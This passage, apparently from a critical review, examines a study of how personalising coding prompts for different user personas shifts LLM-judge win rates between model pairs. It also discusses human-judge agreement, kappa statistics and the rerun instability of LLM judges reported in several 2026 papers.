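A second model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a very different version of the prompt for the same developer. It concerns embedded devices with a 200-millisecond time limit and calls for measurements of speed and memory use against a simpler method. According to the profile, the developer prefers concise output, but this prompt invites a long reply.

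Some rewrites also conflict with the tests. In the version for an AI researcher, the function should return extra values along with True or False. Code that does this would probably fail a test that expects only True or False, so the scoring could favour a model that ignored the request. Itzhak and colleagues found that models solved 87% of problems with both the original and the rewritten prompt. They checked 20 of the failures by hand and judged that all the rewrites had kept the original task.

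### Models, users and controls

Itzhak and colleagues compared four pairs of models, all now well behind current ones:

- GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download
- GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o
- Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B
- Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B

They wrote four personas (a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer) and fixed the weights before running anything. They took 100 problems each from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two collections of short Python tasks with automatic tests. To save money, they used HumanEval+ only for the two pairs that include GPT-5.1.

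Each problem appeared in its original wording, in personalised versions and in neutral paraphrases. The paraphrases, which served as a control, changed the wording without adding anything about the user, for example by starting with "Perform the following task:". The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, but GPT-5.1 did not judge the Gemini and Qwen pairs.

### Qualities the experiment left out

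The judges assessed clarity, tone, workflow fit, cognitive load, anthropomorphism, context awareness (respecting the task's constraints) and persona consistency (suiting the intended user). The last two replaced friction and ambiguity handling. The experiment left out reliability and trustworthiness, which Itzhak and colleagues also call stability and safety.

A single prompt and reply can't properly test any of the four missing qualities.

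| Quality | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Several runs of the same prompt, and several wordings of it |
| Friction | A correction from the user and the model's response to it |
| Ambiguity handling | A user who can answer a clarifying question |
| Trustworthiness | Many requests, including some that the model should refuse |

The scoring would even penalise sensible clarifying questions, because a model that asked one instead of writing code would fail the tests and lose to a model that guessed correctly.

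### How the winner changed

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B on MBPP+.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

Personalising the prompts for the beginner turned an almost certain loss for GPT-5.1 into a clear win, while personalising them for the advanced developer sharply reduced its lead. The neutral paraphrases hardly changed the results, so rewording alone does not explain the shifts.

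Results for the other pairs varied. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's against Gemma 3 4B rose from 48% to 93%. Qwen3-32B's win rate against Qwen3-14B stayed at 54%.

A likely reason for the large shifts is that the judges knew who was asking, but the original prompts didn't tell the models. GPT-OSS-20B's usual long explanations happened to suit the beginner, and GPT-5.1's short solutions suited the developer. The personalised prompts described what each user wanted, so both models could try to provide it, and their default styles mattered less.

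If this is right, the 3% applies to a beginner who types the bare request, and the 77% to one who writes 180 words specifying the format, the background and the follow-up exercises. Few beginners would write the longer prompt.

Itzhak and colleagues also tried adding only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the developer. GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 16% for the beginner and fell to 84% for the developer. They conclude that prompt length alone doesn't explain the main effect, since these prompts were mostly shorter than the neutral paraphrases. But GPT-OSS-20B still won by a wide margin for the beginner, so most of the effect depended on the longer list of requests.

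Another control would be to give the models the developer's prompt but have judges choose for the beginner. If GPT-5.1 still did much better than with the original prompt, the cause would be extra detail in general rather than a match between the prompt and the user.

Correctness had little to do with the change. Both models' code passed the tests on about 94% of the original problems. When Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose by only 8 points, from 2% to 10%, instead of 74. About 66 points of the original rise therefore came from problems where the LLM judges were choosing between two working solutions. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that such problems mostly do not drive the shifts, but they clearly do for this pair of models and this user.

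### Changing the judges, the prompts and the scoring

In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and helped to judge the answers. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with several changes. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B, first on the original prompts and then on the personalised ones.

| Analysis | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
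| Main result | 3% → 77% | 91% → 58% |
| Equal weights for all qualities | 4% → 73% | 91% → 53% |
| One majority vote instead of separate votes | 5% → 80% | 94% → 58% |
| Ties when swapping the replies changes the verdict | 4% → 76% | 92% → 56% |
| HumanEval+ problems | 3% → 60% | 85% → 63% |
| Qwen3-14B as the only judge | 7% → 72% | 88% → 40% |
| Prompts written by Qwen3-32B | 4% → 40% | 82% → 45% |

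The shift is in the same direction throughout, but the winning model varies. With Qwen3-14B as the only judge, GPT-OSS-20B wins for the advanced developer. With prompts written by Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.1 improves greatly for the beginner but still loses more often than it wins.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the figures may be lower with Qwen3-32B's prompts because GPT-5.1 was not one of the judges. For the beginner, this can explain only part of the difference. On GPT-5.1's own prompts, Qwen3-14B gave GPT-5.1 a 72% win rate. Even if GPT-5.1 always voted for itself, GPT-OSS-20B must have given GPT-5.1 nearly 60% for the three judges to average 77%. Without GPT-5.1's votes, the average would still have been about 65% or more, so most of the drop to 40% must come from the prompts.

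As a check, Itzhak and colleagues also chose winners without considering whether the code worked. All 48 win rates matched the main results to the nearest percentage point. This is puzzling because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B each solved only about 82% of the original problems, so ignoring correctness should have changed some outcomes on the rest. One set of figures may be a copy of the other.

The statistical tests for the main results also count each judge's vote separately, although the judges read the same replies. This makes small differences look more certain than they are. The 55% for the intermediate learner was statistically significant in the main results, but the same percentage was not significant when the judges' votes were combined into a single majority vote.

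Itzhak and colleagues also built one profile from a beginner's public Reddit posts and another from Fireship, a YouTube channel about programming, and tested each on 25 problems. For the Reddit beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68%, much as it had for the invented beginner. For the Fireship profile it rose from 28% to 53%, whereas for the invented developer it had fallen. Fireship's profile combines advanced knowledge with a preference for simple explanations, which may be why GPT-5.1's short answers did poorly at first. This suggests that the label "advanced developer" is too broad to predict what a particular expert will like.

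### Checking the judges against people

Six graduate students compared replies in the same way as the LLM judges, for a beginner and an advanced developer. The study had 32 cases, each with two replies to the same prompt, and compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemma 3 4B. It did not compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no person checked the judgements behind the 3% and 77% figures.

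The table shows how often two judges chose the same overall winner or both chose a tie.

| Judges compared | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLMs | 90.9% (kappa 0.81) | 100% (kappa 1.00) |
| Two people | 94.4% (kappa 0.80) | 40.0% (kappa −0.17) |
| A person and an LLM | 89.5% (kappa 0.78) | 50.0% (kappa −0.06) |

On the original prompts, the LLM judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the personalised prompts, people agreed with the LLM judges, and with one another, no more than they would by chance.

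The LLMs agreed perfectly partly because of how Itzhak and colleagues chose the cases. They began with 1,196 and removed those with very long replies, a unanimous tie or too little agreement among the LLM judges. This left 667, from which they drew the 32. In the full experiment, the LLM judges agreed on only 77% of personalised comparisons, with a kappa of 0.34. Selecting cases on which LLMs agree probably also removes many close calls, which may have raised the human figures on the original prompts.

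The low figure for human agreement is also very imprecise. All six students judged two of the 32 cases, and two students judged each of the others. Itzhak and colleagues describe eight personalised cases, but the counts in their results imply that there were ten, including one that all six students judged. Six people form 15 pairs, so that case supplied 15 of the 24 comparisons between students on personalised prompts. If the students had split three against three on it, only six of those 15 pairs would have agreed.

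The students found the task difficult. Some said they had skimmed long replies and found it hard to judge technical preferences they did not share. Itzhak and colleagues therefore call the personalised results inconclusive rather than evidence against the LLM judges. They acknowledge that the judges could still be systematically biased, and recommend larger samples, shorter replies and annotators who resemble the intended users.

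That is a fair reading, but it leaves the main result only partly supported. The human study gives some reason to trust the LLM judges on original prompts, at least for other models. We know the judges changed their preference when the prompts were personalised, but not whether a beginner would.

### Agreement on each quality

Agreement also depended heavily on the quality being judged. The table gives average kappa across all pairs of judges, both people and LLMs. The middle column leaves out cases that either judge called a tie.

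| Quality | Original prompts | Original prompts, without ties | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Persona consistency | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Clarity | 0.27 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Workflow fit | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Context awareness | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cognitive load | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On original prompts, judges agreed closely about tone but hardly at all about whether a reply seemed human. For most other qualities, much of the disagreement was about whether the replies differed enough to name a winner. On personalised prompts, agreement was close to chance for every quality, including tone.

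The beginner's weights make this a bigger problem. Anthropomorphism accounts for 5 of the 22 points and tone for only 1, so the quality that judges agreed on least counts five times as much as the one they agreed on most. With equal weights, GPT-5.1 still won 73% of the beginner's comparisons, which is reassuring, but equal weights can't correct an error that affects several qualities at once.

### Why LLM judges can agree and still be wrong

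LLM judges might share a preference that people lack, such as one for longer replies, or reward replies that merely look personal. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. When the LLM judge had a description of the user, the model's average score for personalisation rose from 0.81 to 1.78. (They describe the scale as 1 to 10, though an average below 1 implies that the judge also gave zeros.) When the judge had no description, the score rose from 1.90 to 8.89, while the score for overall quality fell.

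The same thing could happen with the one-bit problem. The beginner's prompt mentions class surveys, so a reply that brings up survey data will look tailored to that user even if the example explains nothing.

Spohn and colleagues reduce the problem by asking the judge narrow questions about style, such as how persuasive a reply is, and reversing half of the scores at random. Replies that ignore the user should then average 5.5, the middle of the scale, whatever the judge's biases, and they did in the test. Itzhak and colleagues also ask about one quality at a time, which should help, but one of those qualities, persona consistency, is close to the broad question that misled the judge in *APM*.

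Other studies have found LLM judges agreeing for the wrong reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated legal analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a measure similar to kappa, the LLMs agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlation may be weak partly because an average of people who barely agree is a poor standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and another type of automated judge tended to make the same mistakes. Adding more judges, even of a different kind, may therefore not remove a shared bias.

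People who judge on another user's behalf are also guessing, so they are not always a better standard than an LLM judge. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that LLM judges often disagreed with users' own preferences, largely because the descriptions of the users contained too little information. But the LLM judges were about as accurate as people judging for someone else, and reached 80% accuracy when they were highly certain. The graduate students were also judging for someone else, so a better test would ask beginners to judge replies to their own requests.

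LLM judges can also do well at personalised judgements. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with scoring criteria written for each user agreed with human raters about the better reply in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Those pairs were probably much easier to judge than Itzhak and colleagues' pairs, most of which compared two working programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the better replies in *Personalized RewardBench* an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12.

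### Verdicts that change when the judge runs again

An LLM judge may also give inconsistent verdicts on the same replies. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how often this happens using 500 programming and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that relies on LLM judges. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared fixed replies from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. It judged each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts determined whether one model won or the two tied.

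In October 2026, Yorke ran the judge three times on the same day with identical instructions, the same model version and random sampling turned off. GPT-4.1 mini's total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average, 21.2% of the individual outcomes differed between two runs.

The total stayed steady because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 of them in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other. Close comparisons changed most often. When the replies were exactly tied in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% when one reply was strongly preferred in that run.

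Random variation of this kind can't explain a rise from 3% to 77%. It matters more for results near 50%, and for the human study, which compares verdicts on individual cases. Some of the disagreement between LLM judges may also arise because each judge is inconsistent with itself. In Yorke's study, kappa was 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1 and 0.44 to 0.55 between different judges.

Other judges are much steadier. Ayyagari (2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*) ran four judges ten times each, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The 21.2% is not a typical rate for LLM judges, because Yorke deliberately chose two models with almost equal scores, which produces more close calls, and because each outcome combined two verdicts.

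Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also produced a stable ranking overall, although some neighbouring models swapped places. Of 15 expected wins of one model over another, 12 held up in every run with this judge, but only eight held up in every run with every judge that assessed them.

The instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge became more consistent partly because it called more ties. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that detailed prompts made judges of factual answers 28.9 percentage points less lenient, while accuracy rarely changed.

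Consistent judges can also be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that those with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards replies in a particular position. Itzhak and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, which guards against this bias but not against a shared preference for a certain kind of reply.

Yorke could check a few of the judge's verdicts directly. One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but in May the judge decisively preferred the failing program. When Yorke repeated the run in August, the judge chose o3-mini's.
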